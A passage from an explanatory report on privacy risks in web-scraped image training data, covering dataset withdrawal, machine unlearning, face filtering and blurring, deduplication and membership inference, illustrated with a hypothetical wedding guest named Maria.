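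The registry cannot make developers comply, and it depends on one company to keep it running. The catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* lists the registry's public site as under maintenance.

### Asking for removal, and what withdrawal achieves

Someone who finds their picture in a released dataset can ask the curator to delete the entry. For a dataset like LAION-5B, this removes the link and caption but leaves the picture online. Asking the website to remove the picture doesn't delete the dataset entry, so a person who wants both gone has to make both requests, and then ask again for every other copy. Requests can also go to the organizations whose web crawls supply these datasets. Common Crawl (2025) published the legal opt-out requests it had received from publishers, though it later marked the announcement as obsolete.

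Curators have occasionally withdrawn a whole dataset. The best-known case is 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of Carmon and colleagues' half million extra pictures. Its makers, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, took it offline in June 2020, after *Large Image Datasets: A Pyrrhic Win for Computer Vision?* (Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, 2020) documented racist and sexist labels. The makers cited offensive images and derogatory category names, not privacy. They had used nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, as search terms without screening out slurs. They said checking by hand would not solve the problem because there were too many pictures and each was only 32 pixels wide. They asked everyone to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

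Part of Tiny Images is still in use. Ghosh and colleagues trained new models in 2025 on selections from the same 500,000 pictures, so that subset was still circulating five years after the request to stop using the collection. CIFAR-10, another subset, remains a standard test for adversarial robustness. Researchers might argue that the stated reason for the withdrawal doesn't apply to either subset, since people checked CIFAR-10's labels by hand and both are meant to show only animals and vehicles. That defence is fair for CIFAR-10 but weaker for the 500,000 pictures, which were selected by a classifier and include many that are mislabeled. It also doesn't address privacy, which the withdrawal notice never mentioned.

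In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers citing three collections of pictures of people. Two of these, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, had gone offline in 2019 after public criticism. Researchers kept using them, often through derived datasets that others had cleaned, cropped or relabelled and shared under new names. The original curators had no control over these versions, and a newcomer might not realise where the pictures came from.

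Withdrawn data also stays in use through the models trained on it. Xiang and colleagues built FHIBE as an alternative to scraped faces, but two of the face-recognition models they tested on it, ArcFace and CurricularFace, were trained on a cleaned version of the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M dataset.

LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023, after Thiel's team found child sexual abuse images, and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to its announcement, *Releasing Re-LAION 5B* (2024), child-protection organisations supplied lists of known links and image fingerprints, and LAION removed the 2,236 entries that matched. Users could clean their own copies by deleting the same entries, and LAION urged them to switch to the new version.

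This was a real improvement for new users, but it did not affect copies of the old table or the pictures that people had kept. It also did not change CommonPool, which is a separate list despite the overlap. The same method could not help Maria, because no organisation keeps a list of image fingerprints for wedding guests who never agreed to be in a training set.

### Deleting a picture's effect on a model

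Suppose a laboratory deletes Maria's portrait from its drives. Any model it has already trained stays exactly as it was. Training changes the weights θ a little with every batch of images *B*:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t;\, B_t)$$

Here η is the step size and ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The laboratory cannot remove the influence of Maria's portrait just by subtracting the step that included it, because that step changed the weights from which every later step started. Adversarial training spreads the effect further, because the program uses the current weights to compute its attacks on all the other images. If the portrait also helped train the model that assigned pseudo-labels, it may have changed some of those labels too.

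Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen examples without training again from the beginning. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the full dataset, *F* the images to forget and *U* the unlearning procedure, the goal is

$$U\big(A(D),\, D,\, F\big) \approx A(D \setminus F)$$

The right-hand side is a model trained without the forgotten images. Training involves chance, so ≈ means that the two procedures should produce similar models with similar probability, not identical weights.

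*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to meet this goal exactly. The laboratory divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. To remove Maria's portrait, it retrains only the model trained on that portrait, starting from a version saved before the portrait was used. With 20 equal parts, that takes at most about a twentieth of the original work. However, each model is trained on less data, which lowers accuracy, and the loss was greater on harder tasks. Robustness needs even more data than ordinary accuracy, so splitting the training set would probably harm robustness more.

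Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. A simple one trains the model to do worse on the images to be forgotten while continuing to train it on the rest. This takes little compute, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked. A model that had never seen Maria's portrait might still classify it correctly, so a high error on the portrait is the wrong target. An unusually high error could even reveal that someone had asked for the portrait to be removed.

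Researchers compare a model adjusted to remove the influence of certain images with one retrained without them, often using membership inference attacks to look for remaining traces. The result depends on the strength of the attack. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tailored the attack to each example and found that the usual tests had overstated the protection. Some unlearning methods made certain images harder to detect but others easier, including images that nobody had asked to remove.

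Image classifiers can also recover information about images they were made to forget. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to classifiers until accuracy on the forgotten images fell to about 50%, as low as in a model trained without them. After a little more training on only the images meant to be kept, the classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, while that of the model trained without them stayed at about 50%. The methods had evidently hidden the information without removing it.

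An outsider can't confirm that a developer has made a model forget someone's portrait by examining the model's weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows that training with or without a given example can produce the same weights. A developer could therefore claim to have removed the portrait's influence without doing anything. To check the claim, an auditor would need a trustworthy record of how the developer trained the model.

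In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that removing a training example and preventing a model's output from resembling it are different goals, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model retrained without Maria's portrait may still have learned her face from another guest's photograph. A filter that blocks certain outputs leaves the model's weights unchanged. Their main concern is generative AI, which can reproduce a person's likeness. A road-sign classifier can't do that, but it may still have learned from other photographs of a person whose portrait was removed.

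Retraining without the pictures is still the dependable method for a laboratory that expects deletion requests. It can record which image addresses went into each training run and delete the refused ones as requests arrive, so that the next scheduled run excludes them. The delay depends on the cost of training. Monthly retraining would be realistic for a model the size of Carmon and colleagues', but few organisations could repeat a run like ΔCLIP's each time someone requested a deletion.

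## Filtering out people and blurring faces

Removing a picture's influence from a finished model is difficult, so developers have good reason to deal with the people in a scraped collection before training. The strictest option is to leave out every picture with a person in it. Developers can also leave out only sensitive pictures, such as identity documents and medical photographs, or keep everything and blur the faces. Each option depends on software to find the people or sensitive pictures, and nobody can check all the results by hand in a collection of billions.

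### Leaving out every picture with a person

Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, tested whether general vision models need pictures of people in their training data. PASS is a collection of 1.44 million photographs without people. The team started from an existing set of 100 million Flickr photographs and kept the 17 million whose licence allows reuse with credit to the photographer. Dropping damaged and single-colour files left 10 million. The team then used one program to detect faces and another to detect human bodies, and removing the photographs they flagged left 6 million. To stop a few prolific photographers from dominating, the team took at most 80 pictures from each and drew about 1.5 million at random.

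Paid annotators checked all of these pictures for people, body parts, names, licence plates, signatures and offensive content. They flagged about 30,000, or 2%, that the software had let through. The work took three weeks. At that pace, the same annotators would need more than 50 years to check DataComp-1B, so a people-free collection of that size would have to rely almost entirely on software.

To measure how much leaving people out hurts performance, the team trained the same network on several collections, using a method that, like DINOv2's, needs no labels or captions. For most tests, they froze the network and trained only a simple final layer. For the last column of the table, they trained the whole network further on labeled photographs and scored how well it located people, out of 100. ObjectNet contains everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

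| Training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Places (scenes) | Herbarium (pressed plants) | Locating people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.5% | 16.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% | 55.5 |
| ImageNet without people | 65.6% | 14.6% | 50.6% | 42.5% | 55.4 |
| Flickr, people left in | 59.7% | 11.2% | 53.5% | 45.3% | 55.6 |
| PASS | 59.5% | 11.7% | 52.8% | 46.5% | 55.5 |

Removing people from the training pictures made little difference to performance, even on the task of locating people. Models trained on PASS score much lower on ImageNet's own test than models trained on ImageNet, but so do models trained on the Flickr pictures with people left in, so the gap comes from the mix of subjects. When the team chose people-free Flickr pictures that resembled ImageNet's classes, the ImageNet score rose to 62.4%.

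Removing people lowered accuracy much more when the network learned from ImageNet's labels. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.1% on ImageNet and from 51.5% to 40.0% on Places, perhaps partly because some classes, such as "bridegroom", lose nearly all their images. Robust self-training also relies on classes, so removing people may lower its accuracy too.

Leaving people out keeps their faces out of the model, but a people-free collection can still contain personal data. The licence for the pictures in PASS requires naming each photographer, and 552,000 of the pictures have a recorded location. A model also can't learn everything about people from PASS. The network in the last column still needed labeled photographs of people at the end of training, which a developer would have to get, ideally with consent.

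CommonPool's table of links records where the curators' software detected faces. In a random sample of 100,000 entries, Hong and colleagues found that it had detected a face in about 25,000. A developer could skip those links, which make up about a quarter of the pool, but the remaining images would still include faces the software missed and people photographed from behind.

### Leaving out only sensitive pictures

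A developer who wants people in the training set can still drop passports, medical pictures, photographs of children and captions that reveal someone's health or religion. This should usually reduce accuracy only slightly, because much of a scraped pool is dispensable. Gadre and colleagues trained two models on the same number of samples. The one trained on all of CommonPool scored 72.3% on ImageNet, and the one trained on DataComp-1B, 1.4 billion pairs selected from it, scored 79.2%. They selected those pairs for quality, not privacy, so this is only indirect evidence.

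Finding the sensitive pictures is harder. CommonPool's filter for sexual images seems to have removed both too much and too little. In a test on 40,000 random web images, it flagged 14.4% as sexual, while Google's commercial tool flagged 3.5%. Yet Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, found many images from sexually explicit websites still in the pool. The curators noticed that their caption filter worked poorly on other languages, acronyms and innuendo. Some captions don't describe the image at all. One picture of a bicycle in CommonPool is captioned "IMG_2187.jpg", and no keyword search would catch a scanned passport with a caption like that.

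Searching for sensitive words can also remove images of minority groups. A filter that drops every caption mentioning sexual orientation would protect the high school student whom a CommonPool caption names at a queer event, but it would also remove most pictures that identify anyone as gay, including those that people published to be seen. The 2024 study cites an audit that found a similar problem in C4, a large text collection, whose list of banned words disproportionately removed mentions of minority groups.

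A simpler precaution for robust self-training is to delete the captions and metadata, along with any names they contain. This doesn't affect training, because the pseudo-labels come from the images. Asano and colleagues likewise discarded Flickr's tags and descriptions. CLIP-type models need captions, but machine-written ones can replace at least some of them, as in the training of ΔCLIP.

Removing only some personal data may also increase the risk that a model leaks the rest. Hong and colleagues cite research in which removing some personal details led a model to memorize others that remained.

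### Training on blurred faces

Blurring faces keeps the rest of the picture. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) measured how blurring affects accuracy. Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of people, but 17% of its 1.43 million pictures show at least one face, because people wear, hold and sit on the objects in other classes. The share of pictures with faces varies by class, from 97.5% for "bridegroom" to 0.1% for a saltwater fish.

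Amazon's face detector, Rekognition, marked the faces first, and crowd workers then checked every picture and corrected the boxes. In 500 pictures from the ten classes with the most detected faces, these corrections reduced the number of missed faces from 43 to 19.

The team trained 15 networks on the original pictures, on pictures with blurred faces, and on pictures with a gray box over each face. Average accuracy was 70.0%, 69.4% and 69.1%, respectively. The losses were concentrated in objects that people wear or hold near their faces. Blurring lowered top-five accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right class is among the model's five best guesses, by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. These losses matter to a developer who wants to check whether workers are wearing dust masks, but not to one who makes road-sign software.

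Other large changes in accuracy meant little. Accuracy on Eskimo dogs fell by 12.8 points and accuracy on Siberian huskies rose by 16.9, though few of those pictures contain a human face. The two breeds look so alike that the model's choice between them is close to arbitrary, and training on blurred pictures happened to make it choose husky more often.

Yang and colleagues used blurred pictures both to train and to test their models, whereas cameras in use capture unblurred faces. Gadre and colleagues tested small CLIP-type models on standard test collections and found that blurring faces in the training pictures lowered ImageNet accuracy from 28.7% to 28.2% with one selection of data and from 20.9% to 19.6% with another. They call the effect negligible, which is fair for the first result but slightly understates the second.

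None of these three studies reports accuracy under attack. The closest substitute is ObjectNet, which tests models on unusual photographs rather than tampered ones. This matters because robustness can change a lot when ordinary accuracy changes only slightly, as it did in Carmon and colleagues' experiments with extra images. Leaving out every picture with a person might therefore harm a robust model more than the table suggests. Blurring keeps the number of pictures the same, so it may do less harm, but that is a guess. A team could test this by adversarially training one network design on original, blurred and people-free versions of the same collection, then attacking all three models on ordinary test pictures.

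### What CommonPool's face detector missed

CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, using boxes that the curators computed in advance with SCRFD, a free face detector. To save computation, they shrank every image to fit within 224 by 224 pixels before looking for faces. This would reduce a 20-pixel-wide face in a 512-pixel-wide image to about 9 pixels wide.

The curators checked SCRFD against Rekognition on 3,293 images. They counted an image as a success only if the detector found every clearly visible face in it.

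| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRFD | 93.87% | 75.87% | 90.53% |
| Rekognition | 96.57% | 86.09% | 93.75% |

Precision matters little here, since blurring a few cartoons or lampshades harms nobody. Recall is what protects people, and 90.53% means that SCRFD failed on nearly one in ten of the images with faces. The three figures together also give the share *p* of all images that contain a face. The detector's errors are the faces it missed plus its false alarms, so

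$$1 - 0.9387 = p\left[(1 - 0.9053) + 0.9053\left(\frac{1}{0.7587} - 1\right)\right]$$

which gives *p* ≈ 16%. Failures on about a tenth of those come to 1.5% of all images, or roughly 190 million in a pool of 12.8 billion. The curators' own test therefore implied a very large number of visible faces before anyone audited the result.

Hong and colleagues measured the failure directly. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images and picked out the 1,445 in which it found a face and SCRFD found none. Checking these by hand, they counted 854 with human faces, 357 with drawings and 234 false alarms. Scaling up gives

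$$\frac{854}{100{,}000} \times 12.8\ \text{billion} \approx 109\ \text{million}$$

with a 95% interval of 100 to 119 million. This is a lower bound. It leaves out faces that both detectors missed, as well as pictures in which SCRFD found some of the faces but not all, which helps explain why it is smaller than the 190 million implied by the curators' test.

Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, so few strangers could recognise anyone from them. But the auditors also found many sharp, high-quality images of faces. Of the 854 pictures, 155 came with a location, 52 with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At that rate, the whole pool has about six million pictures of young children whose faces the script doesn't blur.

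The missed faces were also younger on average, by Rekognition's estimate, and the pictures were darker. The darker pictures could mean that SCRFD works less well on darker skin, a known problem with face detection, or just that the pictures were badly lit. The curators had checked for bias on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by race, gender and age, and SCRFD found the central face in every picture. This result is reassuring for clear portraits but provides little evidence about small faces in the background of web images. Results depend heavily on the test pictures. *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection* (2021) reports recall from 52% for the weakest detector to 97% for Rekognition on a set of people with distinctive appearances.

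A better detector would solve only part of the problem, because the blurring happens on the user's computer. The links still lead to the original pictures, and anyone can turn off the blurring with a setting in the script. Anyone who wants faces, for example to build a face-search engine, can also use the published boxes to find which links to download and where to crop. Without the boxes, that person would have to download the whole pool and run a detector on it. But withholding them would also have a drawback, because careful developers can use them to skip pictures with faces.

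### Recognising someone whose face is blurred

Even if the script blurs a face correctly, the caption may still name the person. Hong and colleagues searched for captions that linked a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation, and found 139 pictures with faces. The face detector SCRFD had marked faces in only 119 of them.

Without a caption, a friend might recognise Maria from her hair, height, posture or clothes, or from the other guests and the place. Asano and colleagues point out that a stranger could retrieve the original by putting the blurred picture into a reverse image search. Blurring also leaves some information about the face, from which software can sometimes reconstruct a likeness. A plain box removes everything inside it, but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points more than blurring in the ImageNet experiments. It seems the better choice for most robust models, although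 it leaves the clothes and caption unchanged.

Blurring also doesn't stop a model from learning what groups of people look like. Gadre and colleagues tested a model trained on DataComp-1B with face blurring on FairFace pictures. It matched the labeled gender in 91.7% of them and was 86.4% accurate at choosing between "white" and "non-white". The gender result is stronger evidence because FairFace covers seven racial groups in similar numbers, so a model that always answered "non-white" would be right most of the time. The curators suggest that the model learned from faces the detector had missed, from clues outside the face, or from skin colour. Predicting someone's gender doesn't reveal that their photograph was in the training set, so this result doesn't show a leak.

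### Whose pictures a quality filter keeps

Curators filter scraped collections mostly for reasons unrelated to privacy. They want pictures whose captions describe them well, so they use CLIP to score how closely each picture matches its caption and discard the low-scoring pairs. DataComp-1B's curators kept only the top 30% of pairs, then kept only those with English captions and pictures resembling ImageNet's.

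In their 2024 study, Hong and colleagues applied the 30% cut to 12.8 million CommonPool entries. Entries with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" in their captions were among the least likely to be kept, while material related to Western countries was kept more often than the rest. They also used Rekognition to estimate the gender and age of about 11,000 people who were alone in their pictures. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, although the share of pictures kept differed by only 3.8 percentage points between men and women. The share was lowest for women who looked 40 to 69, at 20% to 24%, compared with 28% for men of the same apparent age. Among people who looked under 20, the filter kept a larger share of pictures of girls and women than of boys and men.

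A program guessed these labels from faces, and a caption containing "gay" may not describe the person pictured. The filter may also be responding to differences in how websites write captions. The collection is still unbalanced, and a model trained on it may work less well for the people it mostly leaves out.

The effect on privacy is the opposite. Older women are less exposed to leakage than men of the same age, and girls are more exposed than boys. A developer who counts only how many people a filter removes will miss these differences. Running the same comparison before and after each filter, including the privacy filters, would show who bears the remaining risk and which people the model will have the least data about.

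## Removing duplicate images

Filtering can leave many copies of the same picture in a collection. If a wedding blog and the venue's website have both copied Maria's portrait from the studio's website, a scraper picks it up at three addresses. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical items, so the model trains on only one copy of the portrait. This makes memorization less likely but barely affects collection risk, because Maria is still in the dataset and the developer had to download all three copies to compare them.

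### Why copies make memorization more likely

Training lowers the average loss over all *N* entries in a dataset. If *m* of those entries are the same picture *x*₁, the average is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\,m\,\ell(\theta, x_1) + \sum_{\text{other } x} \ell(\theta, x)\Big]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one picture. On each pass through the data, the program takes *m* steps towards fitting that picture instead of one. Details peculiar to a single photograph, such as the flowers behind Maria, usually have little effect, because the steps for all the other pictures pull the weights in other directions. Two hundred copies pull much harder. Adversarial training should not change this. The program attacks each copy separately, but every altered version still looks like the same portrait.

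The best-known measurement of how duplication affects what models reproduce comes from text models. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often passages occurred in the training data and how often the models reproduced them. The models generated a passage with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, rather than the 10 times that would match the proportions in their data. Training for twice as many passes through the data roughly tripled the rate, for rare and common passages alike.

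They also compared two models that other researchers had trained on the same web text, one after duplicates were removed. In a million samples from each, the ordinary model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the deduplicated one produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

Kandpal and colleagues left open whether duplication matters as much for images. Later experiments suggest that it also leads image generators to memorize. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 after repeating 64 of its pictures between 2 and 800 times. Of 50,000 pictures the model then generated, 16,605 were copies of those 64, although the repeats made up only about a fifth of the training entries. In a second experiment, they added pictures to a smaller collection, and the model began to reproduce them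 at around eight copies. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) similarly reports that models memorize the repeated pictures while still producing new ones based on the rest.

None of this evidence gives a thousandfold figure for images. It also concerns generators, and classifiers don't output images, so the evidence linking copies to leakage is much weaker for robust classifiers.

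### From file hashes to learned descriptions

The simplest check computes a hash of each file, a short code that is the same for identical files. It is fast and almost never wrong, but saving a picture again at a slightly different quality changes the code completely. According to *Nucleus-Image* (2026), exact hashes remove about 3% to 5% of a typical set of crawled pictures, and a search for near-copies removes about 8% more. Comparing web addresses takes even less work because it requires no downloads, but it misses copies on other sites. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found such copies even among the 25 most repeated addresses in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B.

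Perceptual hashes, which child-protection groups use to recognise known abuse images, change little when a picture is slightly altered. The version in *MONET* shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 gray pixels and breaks it down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and records one bit for each, showing whether its strength is above or below the median. The program then counts the bits that differ between two pictures. Resaved or resized copies usually differ in very few.

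Mirroring or cropping a picture can change so many bits of its hash that the copy looks no closer to the original than an unrelated picture does. Unrelated pictures can also get similar hashes, because the hash records little more than the layout. In *MONET*'s examples, a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, got nearly the same hash.

To catch cropped and mirrored copies, developers use a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a descriptor. CLIP can supply these, and so can SSCD, a network trained specifically to give altered copies of a picture similar descriptors. The usual measure of how close two descriptors *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

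$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists are proportional to each other. The developer picks a threshold and treats every pair of images that scores above it as duplicates.

Comparing every pair of pictures is impractical at web scale, since 440 million pictures would require about 190 quadrillion comparisons. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to a few trillion by sorting the descriptors into 50,000 clusters and comparing pictures only within each cluster. However, this method misses copies that land in different clusters.

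### A threshold that gets both cases wrong

Suppose a developer uses SSCD with a threshold of 0.75, which its makers recommend and *MONET* adopted. The blog has mirrored Maria's portrait, cropped it to her face and added a banner, and its copy scores 0.71 against the original. The studio also photographed another guest, Elena, in the same pose under the same flower arch, and her portrait scores 0.82 against Maria's.

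The program keeps both copies of Maria's portrait and treats Maria and Elena as duplicates, so it drops one of the two women's portraits. Raising the threshold to 0.85 separates the women but still misses the blog's copy. Lowering it to 0.70 catches the copy but still treats the women as duplicates. No threshold gets both cases right, because the two women's portraits have a higher similarity score than the two copies of Maria's portrait.

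The scores in this example are invented, but *MONET* describes a real case in which two bar charts with entirely different data scored 0.92 because they shared a template. The recommended threshold comes from a test in which about one match in ten was wrong.

The missed copy is the worse error for privacy because it leaves Maria more exposed to leakage. If Elena's picture is dropped, the trainer loses one image and she is less exposed. A developer who cares mainly about leakage should therefore prefer a lower threshold than one who wants to keep as much data as possible. Near-copies are worth removing, at least in text. *Merlin* (2026) cites research in which a near-copy added about 0.8 times as much memorization as an exact one.

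The developer also has to choose which copy to keep. *MONET* favors the highest-resolution copy, which for a photograph of a person may well be the most revealing. Abbas and colleagues tried three selection rules, and ImageNet accuracy varied by less than 0.2 points. Although they did not test this, a developer could probably keep the copy without a name in its caption and lose almost no accuracy.

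### How much of LAION is duplicated

Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, found roughly 700 million duplicate images, about a third of the collection. They compressed the CLIP descriptors enough to run the search in several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory. Their largest run flagged 682 million images with an estimated precision of 91%, which implies about 620 million real duplicates. They checked that precision against the uncompressed descriptors, so it measures agreement with a full CLIP search, not with human judgment. They expected to miss some duplicates because they wanted to find many quickly.

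The duplicates helped identify images that Stable Diffusion had memorized. Webster and colleagues took 100 of the most repeated pictures and generated nine images from each one's caption. Many were exact copies, whereas an earlier extraction study had generated about 175 million images to find 94. One caption about Sylvester Stallone produced the same photograph every time. But the model did not reproduce some other pictures with very many copies, so the number of copies is only one factor. Webster and colleagues suspect that it also matters how distinctive the captions are and how much they vary between copies.

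### What removal costs in accuracy

Abbas and colleagues worked with 440 million captioned pictures selected from LAION-2B. Even at a strict similarity threshold of 0.97, half of the pictures had at least one duplicate. The team trained CLIP models on smaller and smaller selections and could remove 37% of the pictures with no loss of ImageNet accuracy. The table shows the results of removing half. The last column averages six collections of unusual images, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

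| Pictures kept | Training steps | ImageNet | Average of 24 tasks | Unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 68.74% | 54.12% | 55.94% |
| 50% | 50% | 68.27% | 54.59% | 55.87% |
| 50% | 75% | 69.21% | 55.07% | 56.36% |

With half the pictures and three quarters of the training, the model did slightly better on all three measures. Some individual results changed much more than the averages. When the team removed 37% of the pictures, accuracy rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits and fell by 6.4 points on a set of aerial photographs.

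These models had no adversarial training, and nobody attacked them. In *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial training by adding random duplicates to CIFAR-10. With 30% duplication, an ordinary classifier's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.1%. An adversarially trained classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 41.2% to 27.4%, and its robust accuracy did not improve. This suggests that a robust model has even less to gain from duplicates than an ordinary one. The evidence is weak because 41% is less than half the accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' robust model, and a better-trained network might react quite differently. Aghabagherloo and colleagues left the effect on privacy for later work.

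### Saving compute, protecting tests, protecting people

Developers use the same tools for three purposes, and success at one says little about the others.

Abbas and colleagues wanted to save computing time, so they adjusted the threshold until the dataset was the size they needed. The search for duplicates took about 1% as much computing as training on the full set. Much of what such a search finds has nothing to do with people. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Missing a few thousand portraits would hardly change the computing time saved, but it could matter a great deal to the people in them.

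To make a test fair, a developer has to keep the test images out of training. This means comparing training images with test images, and the developer can ignore duplicates within the training set. *ViCo* (2026), a project on recreating charts, used all three methods in turn. It removed any training image that matched a test image exactly, had a perceptual hash within 4 bits of a test image's, or had a CLIP similarity of at least 0.88 to a test image.

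CommonPool's final pass removed near-copies of test images. The only other deduplication Hong and colleagues describe was of the extracted web addresses and captions. A portrait posted at fifty web addresses could therefore stay in the pool fifty times, as long as it didn't resemble a test image. A developer who skips removing duplicate images because CommonPool is described as "deduplicated" would be making a mistake.

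To protect privacy, the developer should search the training set thoroughly and delete every copy of an image such as a passport scan, because even one remaining copy is too many. The same search would help with deletion requests, because a developer with the hash or descriptor of Maria's portrait could also look for copies at other web addresses.

*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) gives both training efficiency and memorization as reasons for removing about 20% of its pictures. That percentage doesn't show how many copies of people's photographs are left. A developer could check by adding altered copies of some pictures to the collection and counting how many the duplicate search misses.

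### Memorizing a picture that appears once

A model can retain traces of an unusual picture even when the training data contains no copies of it. López Amado and colleagues tested this with a method that requires access to the model. They set a diffusion model to a fixed noise level, gave it a picture and fed its output back in up to 50 times. A memorized picture stays nearly the same even at high noise levels, while others drift away from the original. They counted a picture as memorized if it remained stable up to a higher noise level than 95% of comparable pictures that the model had not trained on.

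By this measure, the model had memorized some colored handwritten digits that appeared just once among 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Regardless of how many copies were added, 88.2% of the added digits that never appeared in 100,000 generated images counted as memorized, compared with 22.0% of added photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection much like CIFAR-10. Developers who only look for copies in a model's output would miss these cases. This kind of memorization is less harmful than reproducing a photograph, because someone must already have the picture to test for it.

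Membership inference on text models gives a similar result. Kandpal and colleagues scored attacks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deduplication lowered the scores of two attacks from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68, but the strongest attack's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) likewise found almost no difference, with scores of 0.683 before deduplication and 0.680 after.

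### One person in many photographs

Maria may also appear in forty different pictures from the wedding. None is a copy of another, so deduplication should keep them all, and a model could still learn her face from the set. *LCMem* (2025) points out that copy detectors miss different images of the same person, while systems that recognise people fail when image quality is poor, and proposes a network that handles both tasks. Using such a network to limit how often each person appears would mean identifying people by their faces or bodies across the whole collection. In Europe, that would probably bring the developer under the rules on biometric data, which would not otherwise apply to a road-sign laboratory.

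### How removing some pictures exposes others

A developer might instead find the pictures that are easiest to detect in the trained model, remove them and train again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). Their membership inference attack, set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 pictures outside the training set, detected 1.5% of the training pictures. Most of these were among the 5,000 easiest to detect, and the rate for the other 45,000 was 0.1%. But after the researchers removed the 5,000 and retrained, the attack detected 0.6% of the remaining pictures, six times what they had expected.

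They favor the explanation that a picture's exposure depends on its neighbors. An odd photograph of a frog is less conspicuous when the training set contains even odder ones like it, and becomes the outlier once those are removed. The effect is local. For one picture, removing ten well-chosen others raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while removing 5,000 random pictures made almost no difference. Deletion requests could also make the remaining pictures more exposed if they come from the people whose pictures are most exposed.

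When Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 near-copies from CIFAR-10, the attack also became much more successful on some of the pictures that had lost their duplicates. This doesn't justify keeping duplicates, because the experiment included or left out each copy independently, so a second copy could hide whether the first had been used. An outsider who wants to know whether Maria's portrait was in the training set doesn't care which copy was used. If the developer used both copies or neither, the outsider has to tell two copies from none, which Carlini and colleagues note is easier than telling one from none.

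## Testing whether a model reveals which images it was trained on

An outsider who has a copy of Maria's portrait could use membership inference to find out whether a model was trained on it. Developers run the same kind of test on their own models to measure the risk of leaking information about the training data.

The information a successful test reveals depends on the training set. For the clinic's skin-cancer classifier, it reveals that someone was a patient. For a model trained on all of CommonPool, it reveals almost nothing new, because anyone can look up the portrait's web address in the public table. With scraped pictures, the test matters most when a developer keeps its list of training images secret or trains on a private selection. In those cases, the test may be the only way for Maria to learn that her portrait was used, so the method can help the people pictured as well as harm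 them.

### Measuring how well a membership test works

To score a test, researchers need members, which are pictures that were in the training set, and non-members, which were not. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. With equal numbers of each, the test's accuracy is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

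Guessing gives an accuracy (*A*) of 50%. Many papers instead report the attacker's advantage, 2*A* − 1, which equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). The advantage is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect test.

Two attacks can be equally accurate even when only one can identify any members reliably. Suppose a researcher tries two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first flags 520 members and 480 non-members, and the second flags 40 members and no non-members. Both are 52% accurate, but the first is close to useless against any particular person, while the second exposes 40 people with no false alarms. Researchers therefore now usually report the true positive rate (TPR) at a very low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1%.

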